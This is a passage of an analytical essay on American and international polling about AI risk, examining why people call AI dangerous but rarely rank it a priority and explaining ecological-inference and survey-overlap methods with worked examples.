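This explanation overlaps with the previous one, because one of the classes is made up of people who each hold both views. In Bao and colleagues' study, 29% of Americans belonged to a class that expected both high risks and high benefits. That share is close to the result of the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, where at most 25.5% could have expected both high risk and high benefit for society, although the questions and cut-offs differed.

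Bao and colleagues found that people who paid similar amounts of attention to political and science news were more likely to be ambivalent, while those who paid much more attention to political news tended to be negative. Their survey can't show whether the news shaped the opinions or the opinions guided what people read. If the news shaped the opinions, people could move from one group to another by changing what they follow, and the groups would be less settled than the example of the nurse and her brother suggests.

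A class's name can also mislead. Rafe and colleagues call their smallest class "AI Ambivalent", but its members were the most excited about AI, the most trusting of it, and among the least worried, so they are the closest thing in that survey to an unworried group.

A Hong Kong study suggests that few people belong to any camp. In June 2023, Lau, Shum and colleagues (2023), in *Admiration, Skepticism, Indecisiveness?*, gave Schepman and Rodway's questionnaire to 750 smartphone users aged 45 and over. They used latent profile analysis, a version of the method for numerical scores, to group people by how positive and how negative they were about AI and how powerful they thought it was compared with humans. Admirers made up 18.4% of the sample and skeptics 12.3%. Admirers tended to be men with higher incomes and more skill with mobile devices.

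The other 69.3%, whom Lau and colleagues call indecisive, scored in the middle on all three measures. Middling scores on both the positive and negative scales suggest mild or uncertain feelings more than strong, conflicting ones. The researchers also held focus groups about smartphone use with people of similar age, and AI rarely came up.

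## Fourth explanation: fear of AI without political priority

People who never bring up AI may still think it is dangerous. Respondents answer "Is AI dangerous?" with a belief about the technology, but to answer "What matters most?" they have to rank it against everything else on their minds. If most people think AI is dangerous but rank it low, the polls don't conflict, because one person with settled and consistent views could give both answers.

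This explanation depends on people giving AI low political priority and on their fear of it being sincere. Polls can measure the priority directly, but sincerity is harder to establish because respondents face no consequences for their answers.

### Where AI ranked in 2026

Every month, Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In September 2026, when Quinnipiac and Politico found that majorities saw AI as a threat to humanity, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology. The government or poor leadership came first with 30%, followed by the cost of living with 13%, the economy in general with 11% and immigration with 10%. Between March and September, technology reached 1% in three months and rounded to zero in the other four.

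That 1% may slightly understate concern about AI. In 2025, Gallup's September interviews ran from the 2nd to the 16th. If the 2026 round kept to a similar schedule, many respondents answered before 8 September, when the resignation at Anthropic set off the month's alarm. Gallup also sorts answers into categories, and may have put "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment or jobs, so AI would still be far down the list even if all of them were worried about AI.

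The congressional elections of 3 November prompted many more polls, and some had much higher figures for AI. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a survey of 1,119 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC), in which 35% put AI among the most important issues for their vote. It also cites Gallup's October poll, in which 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centres (the warehouses of computers that run AI) extremely important.

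| Poll in 2026 | How people answered | Topic | Result | A leading issue in the same poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | One issue, in their own words | AI | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Gallup, September | Own words, about 1.3 answers each | Computers or technology | 1% | Government or poor leadership, 30% |
| AP-NORC, October | Any number of issues | AI | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October | Rating of each issue | Building data centres | 30% "extremely important" | Iran war, 47% |
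| NBC exit poll, November | Rating of each issue | AI and data centres | 56% "crucial" or "major" | Government corruption, 90% |

The exit poll figure comes from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which also reports that only 23% of the voters NBC polled chose "crucial". In a separate AP survey, about one in four voters called AI data centres crucial. According to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found after the election that AI drove the votes of 1% of people, the lowest figure for any option. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

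Much of this evidence is about data centres, which people oppose for reasons unrelated to human extinction. In late October, the polling firm TrueDot.ai, with funding from OpenAI, asked 1,952 registered voters what worried them about data centres. Higher electricity bills were named by 23% and harms from AI by 15%. The share of voters who gave priority to extinction was therefore probably well below the figures in the table for data centres.

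### Why the format changes the ranking

Suppose 60 of 100 people score the cost of living 9 out of 10 for importance and AI 8, while the other 40 score immigration 9 and AI 4. A pollster who asks about each issue separately, and counts scores of 7 or more as "very important", will report that 60% find AI very important. A second pollster who asks each person to name only the most important issue will report 60% for the cost of living, 40% for immigration and zero for AI. If the second pollster allows two answers, AI rises from zero to 60%, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

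Rating questions let people call everything important. In the AP-NORC poll, the figures for the economy, the cost of living, health care, the Iran war and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent called more than three of the five important. Answers to Gallup's open question, by contrast, added up to between 133% and 137% in every month from March to September, so one problem can generally gain mentions only if others lose them.

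Two polls used both question formats on the same people, which rules out differences between samples. In a July Pew Research Center survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, but when registered voters were asked which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, fewer than 4% named AI. *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports a similar result from a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election. In that poll, 42% of registered voters called limiting data centres very important or the most important issue, but 48% chose the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26% chose democratic norms and 13% chose immigration, leaving at most about 13% for everything else.

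A list also reminds people of problems they would not have thought of. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed this in 1987 by asking Americans in two ways what the country's most important problem was. When people answered in their own words, about 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When a different group saw those four problems on a list and could still name any other, 60% chose one of the four. If people left out AI only because they didn't think of it, a list should raise its share in the same way. TrueDot offered 15 issues, and 3% chose data centres, which came 14th. In an NBC News poll that October, 3% also named AI data centres as the most important issue. Listing AI seems to add very little. Allowing more answers doesn't help much either. When AP-NORC (2025) let people list up to five problems for the government to work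 on in 2026, AI was not among the ten most common.

Wording also affects answers to rating questions. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". The other half first said whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. The strength of the top label also matters. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote, while Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*, reports that 50% called it "extremely important". So it makes more sense to compare AI with other issues in the same poll than with AI in a different one. AI came last of the five issues that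 EconoTimes lists from AP-NORC, 50 points behind the economy.

### Why a feared danger might rank low

The best-known explanation of why people neglect large dangers is the "finite pool of worry", an idea that the psychologist Elke Weber popularised. According to this idea, people can worry only so much, so new worries displace old ones. In 2026, Americans had a war with Iran, rising fuel prices and a widely disliked government to worry about as well as AI.

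In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related claim, made by critics of AI companies, that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms that are already happening, such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or promoted its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms.

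The result is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, at least when both worries are about AI. But Hoes and Gilardi asked how concerned people were, and someone can become more concerned about one danger without becoming less concerned about another. An experiment would have to make participants choose between dangers to measure priority, for example by dividing a budget. The participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, so extinction seems to rank low even among people's worries about AI.

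Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2023 after studying worry about climate change during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate, but they gave it less attention. If worry about AI works the same way, a war or rising prices could lead fewer people to mention AI to Gallup, even while their fear of it stayed the same.

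Timing probably matters too. Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", and many people who fear extinction do not expect it soon. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, more than twice as many people thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten years.

People may also set aside a danger they feel unable to influence. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, argued in 1992 that frightening messages lead people to act only if they believe acting will work. Otherwise they manage the fear itself, for instance by not thinking about it. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said at a Newsweek event that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about any one thing AI was doing (reported by Mills).

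Data centres allow a rough comparison, because they are nearby and voters can stop them. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, Lundry reports, people split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted to restrict them won 46. Distance and control would explain why people act on a local data centre and not on a threat to humanity. But people also expect a local data centre to raise their electricity bills, so the two cases differ in what people fear as well.

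Voters who care about AI may find that the candidates don't differ on it. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI policy and found that the parties' average positions were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres. If two candidates hold the same view of AI safety, even a voter who fears AI can't use the issue to choose between them. Poll questions about how important an issue is to people's vote therefore understate how much people care about it when the parties agree.

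There is less evidence that people leave AI to others because they trust them to handle it. Quinnipiac and Pew found that most Americans have little trust in AI companies' leaders or in the government's ability to regulate AI. A weaker version of the idea fits Cygnal's results better. People may want the government to act without believing that it will or thinking it is their job to make it act.

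### Tests with something at stake

More people may agree that AI is dangerous than would act on that belief, because agreeing requires no sacrifice. Researchers could test this by asking people to pay real money to reduce the risk of AI catastrophe, but such studies seem to be scarce. Some polls at least mention a trade-off. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In Politico's, 48% said AI is good enough and development should pause, while 31% preferred to carry on. These answers suggest that many people would accept slower progress, but they don't show it, because respondents didn't have to give anything up.

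Elections involve real choices, but the evidence on whether AI affects votes is mixed. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records favouring rapid AI adoption, but this means little without the same figure for Republicans who won, many of whom may have had similar records. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than other Democrats, but suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats less to gain from the issue. Prices and President Trump's unpopularity also helped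 Democrats everywhere, so the results can't show how many votes AI moved.

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, finds hardly any change in behaviour. It cites a Yahoo News/YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. It also notes that only about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest AI safety protest yet.

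Neither comparison is a fair test of belief. One person who stops using a chatbot does nothing to stop a company building a more powerful system, so a frightened person has little reason to quit. Marching takes far more commitment than believing, and few people march even for causes they care about. SmarterArticles also treats the absence of AI from a Gallup list of 16 worries as a sign of indifference. But Gallup chose the list, so respondents could not express a worry it left out. The open question is better evidence of low priority, because people could have named AI and didn't.

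### The climate precedent

Decades of polling on climate change show the same combination of concern and low priority. Since 1989, Gallup has asked Americans how much they worry about global warming. In 2016, 64% worried a great deal or a fair amount. In Pew polls from 2022 and 2023, 54% called climate change a major threat to the country, while 37% thought it should be a top priority for the president and Congress, which placed it 17th of 21 issues. In September 2026, 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem, the same share that named technology.

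In a 2018 AP-NORC survey, 57% of Americans were willing to pay an extra dollar a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but most refused to pay ten. People's concern about AI could likewise be strong enough for only a small sacrifice, though climate change has been a partisan issue in the United States for much longer, and people can already see some of its effects.

The comparison with climate change supports the fourth explanation because it shows that many people can worry about a danger for decades without putting it first. It also counts against the hope that AI's low priority is only temporary. Hurricanes, fires and heatwaves have repeatedly reminded Americans of climate change, but none has moved it to the top of Gallup's list.

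### Is the fear hollow?

The main objection to this explanation is that people who truly believed AI might kill everyone would care about little else. If so, the low priority people give AI would show that they hardly believe it, and that the polls measure their willingness to agree with alarming statements.

This explanation fits moderate worry better than extreme worry. The 26% of Politico's respondents who saw a moderate risk could reasonably put the cost of living first, since they face high prices now and may never face a catastrophe. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are harder to explain. If Gallup's sample resembles Politico's, fewer than one in ten of that 17% can have named technology as a leading problem. Some may see no point in naming a problem they think nobody can solve. Others probably chose the strongest answer to express worry and don't literally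 expect humanity to end.

Defenders of the explanation reply that an issue can become a priority quickly, so a low ranking today doesn't show that people's concern isn't real. In Gallup's polling, fewer than 1% of Americans named terrorism as the most important problem before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 46% did a month later. Mentions of economic problems fell from 39% to 20% over the same weeks, although the country was in a recession. During the financial crisis, they rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009. Reason makes a similar argument about data centres, calling 3% a lot for an issue that it thinks nobody would have named in 2024.

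Such jumps show that rankings can change in weeks, but they don't show that people held a sincere fear beforehand. Few Americans had named terrorism, or perhaps even thought about it, before the attacks. A public with no real belief about AI could react just as strongly to an AI disaster. The warnings of September 2026 were also a much weaker stimulus than an attack or a financial crisis, because they were predictions. They dominated the news for weeks, yet in AP-NORC's poll of 8–12 October, 65% of adults didn't include AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote.

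## What totals can reveal about individuals

The second and third explanations predict different values for the share of people who are both alarmed and hopeful about AI, a number that pollsters could easily publish but seldom do. That share should be large if the same people hold both views, and close to the smallest value the overall totals allow if different people hold them. An analyst who has only the totals can use arithmetic to narrow the range of possible values, but needs assumptions to narrow it further.

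### The range that two toplines allow

With a for the proportion of people who are anxious and b for the proportion who are excited, the overlap rule becomes

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ proportion who are both ≤ min(a, b)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. In 1953, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis proposed that social scientists use the same logic on census figures. The bounds require no assumption about how people think. They are as tight as the toplines allow, because for every value in the range there is a population that would produce the same toplines.

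In a June 2026 poll of 1,690 American adults, 61% agreed that they felt anxious about the rise of AI, and 48% agreed that they were excited about the possibilities it brings to their lives (Verasight, *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited*, 2026). Between 9% and 48% must therefore have agreed with both statements. The table shows the two extremes and what the answers would look like if anxiety and excitement were unrelated.

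| Share of adults | Smallest overlap | Feelings unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious and excited | 9% | 29% | 48% |
| Only anxious | 52% | 32% | 13% |
| Only excited | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 20% | 39% |

In the first column, 91% of people have only one of the two feelings, which roughly fits the third explanation. In the last column, every excited person is also anxious, as we would expect under the second explanation. The correlation between the two answers could be anything from −0.83, close to perfect opposites, to 0.77.

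Even the minimum is uncertain. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the full report on the same poll, gives the totals as 60% and 47%, apparently because they are sums of rounded percentages. That lowers the minimum to 7%. If both of the original totals were too high by the full margin of error, 2.8 points, the minimum would be about 3%.

Strong feelings overlap less. Only 21% strongly agreed that they were anxious and 12% that they were excited, so at most 12% can have strongly agreed with both. In the 2025 Wisconsin survey, at most about a quarter of Americans could have expected both high risk and high benefit for society. This is compatible with Verasight's lower limit, which concerns excitement about people's own lives. In neither survey could a majority have had strong feelings on both sides.

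In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in daily life, so between 7% and 34% held both views. If the figure were 34%, every American who expected good from AI would also be concerned about human survival, and if it were 7%, four in five of them would not be. Even the exact figure wouldn't show whether people's views conflict, because someone can expect AI to improve daily life and still fear for humanity. Verasight's two statements have the same weakness, since one is about the rise of AI and the other about the respondent's own life.

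Some other pairs of answers guarantee much more overlap. In the same Verasight survey, 85% were concerned about AI systems that humans can no longer control or shut down, and 61% were excited about AI's potential benefits for scientific research, so at least 46% were both. But the question about control offered only "very", "somewhat" and "not at all" concerned, so a person with slight doubts had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all". If we count only the 46% who were very concerned, the guaranteed overlap falls to 7%.

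Totals are more useful for setting an upper limit on the size of a group. In a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, reported by Texas Scorecard (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in March and 35% were very or somewhat excited. At least 15% were therefore both, which is 43% of everyone who was excited. At most 20% of adults, give or take sampling error, can have been excited but unconcerned, though the third explanation doesn't require the unworried to be excited.

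### How subgroups narrow the range

The range can shrink if the pollster also publishes both figures for subgroups. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. In one, 90% are anxious and 20% excited, and in the other, 30% are anxious and 76% excited. We can apply the rule to each group and then average the results.

| Group | Anxious | Excited | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
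| First half | 90% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Second half | 30% | 76% | 6% | 30% |
| Country, from the two groups | 60% | 48% | 8% | 25% |
| Country, from toplines alone | 60% | 48% | 8% | 48% |

The maximum falls from 48% to 25% because the groups lean in opposite directions. Few people in the first group are excited and few in the second are anxious, so neither group can include many people who are both. The minimum stays the same because the two percentages add up to more than 100 in each group. Whenever that is true of every group, the groups' minimums average out to the national one.

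Dividing the same country differently would raise the minimum instead. Suppose that in one half 90% were anxious and 80% excited, while in the other 30% were anxious and 16% excited. The national totals would still be 60% and 48%, but the share of people who were both anxious and excited would have to be between 35% and 48%. One half of the country would feel strongly about AI in both directions and the other would hardly care, which would support the second explanation.

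Subgroups therefore lower the maximum only if the anxious outnumber the excited in one group and the excited outnumber the anxious in another. They raise the minimum only if the two percentages add up to more than 100 in one group and less than 100 in another. Verasight's age groups meet neither condition.

| Age | Anxious | Excited | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 50% | 16–50% |
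| 30–49 | 59% | 53% | 12–53% |
| 50–64 | 55% | 48% | 3–48% |
| 65 and over | 64% | 39% | 3–39% |

In every age group, more people are anxious than excited, and the two percentages add up to more than 100. Averaging the four groups' ranges therefore gives the national range again, apart from rounding, so breaking the results down by age doesn't narrow the estimate of the overlap.

Dividing people by party or AI use might work slightly better, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center breaks down its results by both. But the worried outnumber the hopeful in most American demographic groups, and the differences between groups are usually modest. Narrowing the range would probably require groups defined by several traits, such as older Democrats who never use AI, and published tables usually divide people by one trait at a time.

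### When the two questions come from different polls

Newspapers often compare the topline result of one poll with that of another. If we combined Quinnipiac's 73% from September with Verasight's 48% from June, the rule would imply that between 21% and 48% of Americans are excited about AI and concerned about human survival. That calculation assumes that both polls perfectly measured the same, unchanging public, but the firms recruited people differently, and September's alarming news came between the two polls.

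Statistical matching, which market researchers also call data fusion, is a more elaborate way to join two surveys. Suppose one survey asked about anxiety and another about excitement, and both recorded each person's age, sex, education and party. For each person in the first survey, the analyst finds someone in the second with the same traits and copies over that person's answer about excitement. Everyone in the combined file then seems to have answered both questions, and the analyst can cross-tabulate the answers as usual.

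The method needs a strong assumption, which statisticians call conditional independence. It holds that among people with the same traits, the two answers are unrelated:

share who are both = share who are anxious × share who are excited

In the invented country where the two groups lean in opposite directions, matching by group would give 90% × 20% = 18% for the first group and 30% × 76% = 22.8% for the second, an average of 20.4%. The matched file would give about 20% wherever the true figure fell between 8% and 25%, the full range of possible values.

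This assumption is a serious problem here because the second and third explanations differ on whether a person who fears AI is also likely to have hopes for it. Statistical matching assumes from the start that, among similar people, one feeling has no bearing on the other. The economist Christopher Sims raised this objection in 1972, soon after Benjamin Okner had used matching to merge a survey of American households with a file of tax returns. Matching on more traits helps if those traits explain why fear and hope tend to occur together or separately. But age, religion, income and the like explain very little of people's opinions about AI, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assumption.

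Subgroup ranges are also less reliable when the two answers come from different surveys. Within one survey, the rule holds exactly for the people interviewed, however small the groups. But suppose two surveys each include ten retired teachers, and by chance nine in the first are anxious and nine in the second are excited. We would conclude from the rule that at least 80% of retired teachers are both, even if the true shares are 60% and 50% and the guaranteed overlap is only 10%. As an analyst divides two surveys into smaller groups, the ranges will narrow, partly because of noise.

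A third survey can correct much of this error. If a few hundred people answer both questions, the analyst can estimate how strongly the two answers are related within each group and build that into the matched file. Even without matching, those interviews would give a rough estimate of the overlap.

### Robinson's reversal

Researchers often have totals for many places but no data on individuals. Election results are the standard example, since officials publish each precinct's totals but ballots are secret. Ecological inference is the use of data on areas or groups to estimate how individuals behave. Social scientists did this freely until 1950.

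That year the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, compared the two kinds of data using the 1930 census. Among the 97 million Americans aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the United States, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was positive for individuals, at 0.118. But the correlation between the percentage of foreign-born people in each state and the percentage who were illiterate was −0.526. For the census's nine large regions, it was −0.619.

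Someone with only the state figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans, when in fact they were less literate. The usual explanation is that immigrants had settled mostly in states where the native-born population was unusually literate. In the state figures, this settlement pattern outweighed the difference in literacy between immigrants and their neighbours.

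Robinson argued that a state's totals don't determine how the two traits combine within the same people, just as a poll's topline results don't determine how each respondent's answers to different questions combine. The correlation also depends on which areas are compared. For race and illiteracy, it was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions. Merging states into regions made the relationship look stronger, although the people were the same.

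### Estimating individuals from areas

Robinson concluded that correlations between areas could not stand in for correlations between individuals. In 1953, the statistician Leo Goodman showed that regression could nevertheless recover individual behaviour under one condition. Suppose that we know what share of each town is excited about AI (E) and what share is anxious (A). If p is the proportion of excited people who are anxious, and q is the proportion of everyone else who are anxious, then

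A = p × E + q × (1 − E)

This equation is true of any town by definition. Goodman's method requires p and q to be the same in every town, or to vary in ways unrelated to E. The towns will then lie along a straight line, and we can read q from its height where nobody is excited and p from its height where everybody is.

In three equally large invented towns, 20%, 50% and 80% of people are excited, and 68%, 50% and 32% respectively are anxious. Anxiety falls by 18 points for each 30-point rise in excitement, or 0.6 points per point. Extending this line to zero excitement gives q = 80%, the share of unexcited people who would be anxious. Extending it to 100% gives p = 20%, the share of excited people who would be anxious. Across the three towns, 10% of residents would then hold both feelings.

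The same totals also fit another explanation. Perhaps everyone in the first town is anxious because it lost its main employer to automation, while everyone in the third is calm because it gained a prosperous software firm. Within each town, excited people would then be as anxious as their neighbours.

| Town | Excited | Anxious | Both, if p and q are the same in every town | Both, if neighbours are equally anxious | Possible overlap |
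|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 68% | 4% | 14% | 0–20% |
| Second | 50% | 50% | 10% | 25% | 0–50% |
| Third | 80% | 32% | 16% | 26% | 12–32% |
| All three | 50% | 50% | 10% | 21% | 4–34% |

In the second story, 21% hold both feelings, more than twice Goodman's estimate. Goodman's method fails here because people's anxiety varies with the makeup of their town, which researchers call a contextual effect. Everyone in the third town is calm, but the regression attributes that calm to its excited residents.

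The estimate in the fifth column comes from the neighbourhood model, which David Freedman and colleagues proposed in 1991. It makes the same kind of assumption as statistical matching, with towns in place of demographic groups, and it fails if excited people differ from their neighbours. The last column applies the overlap rule to each town, as Duncan and Davis recommended. This method makes no such assumption and cannot be wrong about these towns, but it gives a range 30 points wide.

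A good fit doesn't help to choose between the two stories, because the three towns lie exactly on Goodman's line in both. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) criticises researchers for offering such a fit as validation, and argues that most of them also impose the neighbourhood model without realising it. Sometimes, though, the regression produces impossible estimates, which are a sign that something is wrong. If 86%, 50% and 14% of people in the three towns were anxious, the line would imply that 110% of unexcited people and −10% of excited people were anxious.

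In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (1997), the political scientist Gary King reports that older methods had produced impossible results, such as −20% of African Americans voting. King's method prevents this by combining the bounds with a statistical model. In the third town, 80% are excited and 32% are anxious, so p, the share of excited people who are anxious, must be between 15% and 40%. Each possible value of p fixes the value of q, the share of everyone else who are anxious. The method treats the towns' pairs of p and q as draws from one bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%, and estimates where that distribution most likely lies. It then uses the distribution to choose among the pairs that each town's totals allow.

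King tested the method on data where individual answers were known, such as voter registration by race in the American South and poverty by sex in South Carolina, and found that it performed well. But the basic version assumes that p and q don't depend on the composition of the area. Only one pair of values, 20% and 80%, fits all three invented towns, so the method would give an answer close to Goodman's, whichever story was true. King's extended model allows for contextual effects, but totals often contain little information about how large those effects are, so an analyst may have to get that information from another source. King also warned that no method of this kind can be accurate in every case.

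A later paper, *Ecological Regression With Partial Identification* (2020) by Wenxin Jiang, King and colleagues, calculates a range instead of a single estimate, which is less precise but safer. The method lets p and q change steadily with an area's composition. The researchers tested it on 8,430 datasets for which the true answer was known. According to a summary by Poliscidata, their rule for when to use the new range applied to 88% of the datasets, and in those the range was on average about 44% narrower than Duncan and Davis's and contained the true value about 99% of the time.

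*Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) uses only an assumption about the direction of differences. In its most useful form, the assumption is that differences between neighbours run in the same direction as differences between places. The paper applies this to COVID-19 vaccination in American counties. If Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, then people in heavily Republican counties should also have been less likely to be vaccinated, whatever their own party, because of local policies and social norms. Under this assumption, between 61% and 81% of Democrats were vaccinated, compared with between 33% and 56% of Republicans. Without it, the county totals were consistent with equal vaccination rates in both parties.

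For the three invented towns, the same assumption would put the overlap between 10% and 21%, with Goodman's regression at one end and the neighbourhood model at the other. But the assumption can fail, as it does in Robinson's data. Immigrants were less literate than their neighbours but lived in more literate states, so the two differences pointed in opposite directions. Elzayn and colleagues checked the assumption with the health records of about a million people, linked to their voter registration. Applying their method to feelings about AI would require individual data of that kind.

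### Excited countries and nervous countries

The AI Monitor, an annual Ipsos survey, is the most tempting source for ecological inference about attitudes to AI. It asks people in about thirty countries whether products and services that use AI make them excited and whether they make them nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) plots the 2025 results by country, based on responses from 23,216 adults. North American and European countries generally cluster at low excitement and high nervousness. People in China and Indonesia are the most excited, and fewer than half of the people there are nervous. Across all the countries, though, excitement and nervousness are not closely correlated.

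The clusters don't establish the third explanation, that excited people are not nervous, because the chart compares countries, and countries differ in more than their mix of personalities. People in some countries may agree more readily with any statement, which would raise both percentages. Ipsos' online samples in several emerging economies are also more urban and educated than the population, so the chart may partly compare city dwellers in one country with everyone in another.

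The 2026 figures show how inferring individuals' views from national totals could go wrong. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 62% of people in Great Britain were nervous and 29% were excited, down eight points in a year. The averages for all 32 countries were 50% nervous and 51% excited. Extending a straight line through those two points to 0% and 100% excited, as in Goodman's method, would imply that 23% of excited people and 78% of everyone else are nervous. About 7% of Britons would then be both. A line can be drawn through any two points, so this isn't a real estimate, but a regression on all the countries would also assume that an excited Briton is as likely to be nervous as an excited Indonesian.

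Data on individuals suggest a much higher figure than 23%. In the UK chatbot survey of December 2025, at least 61% of people enthusiastic about the benefits were also worried about the risks. In Quinnipiac's March poll, at least 43% of excited Americans were also concerned. The comparison is rough because the questions differ from Ipsos', and "worried about the potential risks" is probably easier to agree with than "nervous". But both percentages are minimums, and both are well above 23%.

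The relationship may still run in the same direction among individuals, since more fearful people seemed to be slightly less hopeful in both the UK and Japanese surveys. A strong negative relationship would leave few people with both feelings, but a weak one allows many to have both, as in the UK survey.

This evidence covers only a few of the countries in the AI Monitor, and none of it uses the Monitor's own questions. Ipsos asks the same respondents about excitement and nervousness, so it could calculate how many people in each country report both, but it does not appear to have published those figures.

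### Asking the same people both questions

The most direct design, which is also inexpensive, is to ask the same people both questions in one survey and publish the cross-tabulation. Verasight has already asked 1,690 people both questions. Allowing for its weighting, a cross-tabulation could estimate the share who are both anxious and excited to within about 2.5 points, while the published totals only narrow that share to a 39-point range.

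Each of Verasight's two questions has four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so the full table has 16 cells and would show more than the overlap alone. If the second explanation were right, many people would agree with both statements, and a sizeable number would strongly agree with both. If the third were right, most people would agree with one statement and disagree with the other. If many people somewhat disagreed with both, that would suggest the public has no strong feelings about AI.

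The wording of the two questions matters as much as the table. Both should be about the same thing, such as AI's effect on humanity. The pollster should also ask them in random order and give some respondents a reversed statement, such as "I feel calm about the rise of AI", to detect people who tend to agree with any statement. Verasight removes respondents who give the same answer to every item in a list, which catches the most careless ones but not those who merely tend to agree.

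For the conflict over extinction, the pollster would pair the threat to humanity with the claim that the warnings are exaggerated. Among published polls, Jain's comes closest, since it crosses belief in extinction with the issues voters rank highest. But its public summary gives only one combined figure, and only paying subscribers can see the full cross-tabulations.

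## Do the same people give the same answers later?

A single survey can't always tell settled views from guesses, so some researchers interview the same people again.

### What a steady percentage can hide

Most polls that follow opinion over time are repeated cross-sections, in which a new sample answers the same question each time. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, for example, surveys about 1,600 people in Germany every six months for its monitor of opinion on AI. This design measures net change, the difference between one total and the next. A panel study, which questions the same people again, also measures how many changed their answers.

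Suppose a pollster asks the same 100 people in March and in September whether AI threatens humanity.

| | Yes in September | No in September | Total in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in March | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No in March | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total in September | 50 | 50 | 100 |

A repeated cross-section, which surveys different people each time, would show 50% in both rounds and no change. The panel shows that 40 of the 100 people changed their answer, 20 in each direction. The totals would be the same if nobody had changed, and about the same if everyone had answered by coin toss, in which case about 50 would have changed. The correlation between the two rounds would be 1 in the first case and about 0 in the second. Here it is 0.2, much closer to the coin-toss case.

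A two-wave survey doesn't necessarily question the same people twice. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after it. The paper compares the two samples as wholes, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed their answers. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. If both samples were accurate, at least 7% of the public must have changed their answer, but up to 53% could have, if all of the original 23% dropped that answer and a different 30% adopted it.

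### Converse against Achen

Philip Converse based his claim that many Americans had no real opinion on policy on interviews with the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, their 1960 answers matched their 1956 answers about as closely as they matched their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. Converse inferred that some people held an opinion and kept it, while the rest answered as if at random.

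Christopher Achen reanalysed the same interviews in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and blamed the questions for the changes in people's answers. He argued that nearly everyone has an opinion, but a vague question measures it badly, the way a faulty bathroom scale shows a different weight each morning for someone whose weight hasn't changed. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in its answers that reflects real differences between people rather than this kind of error.

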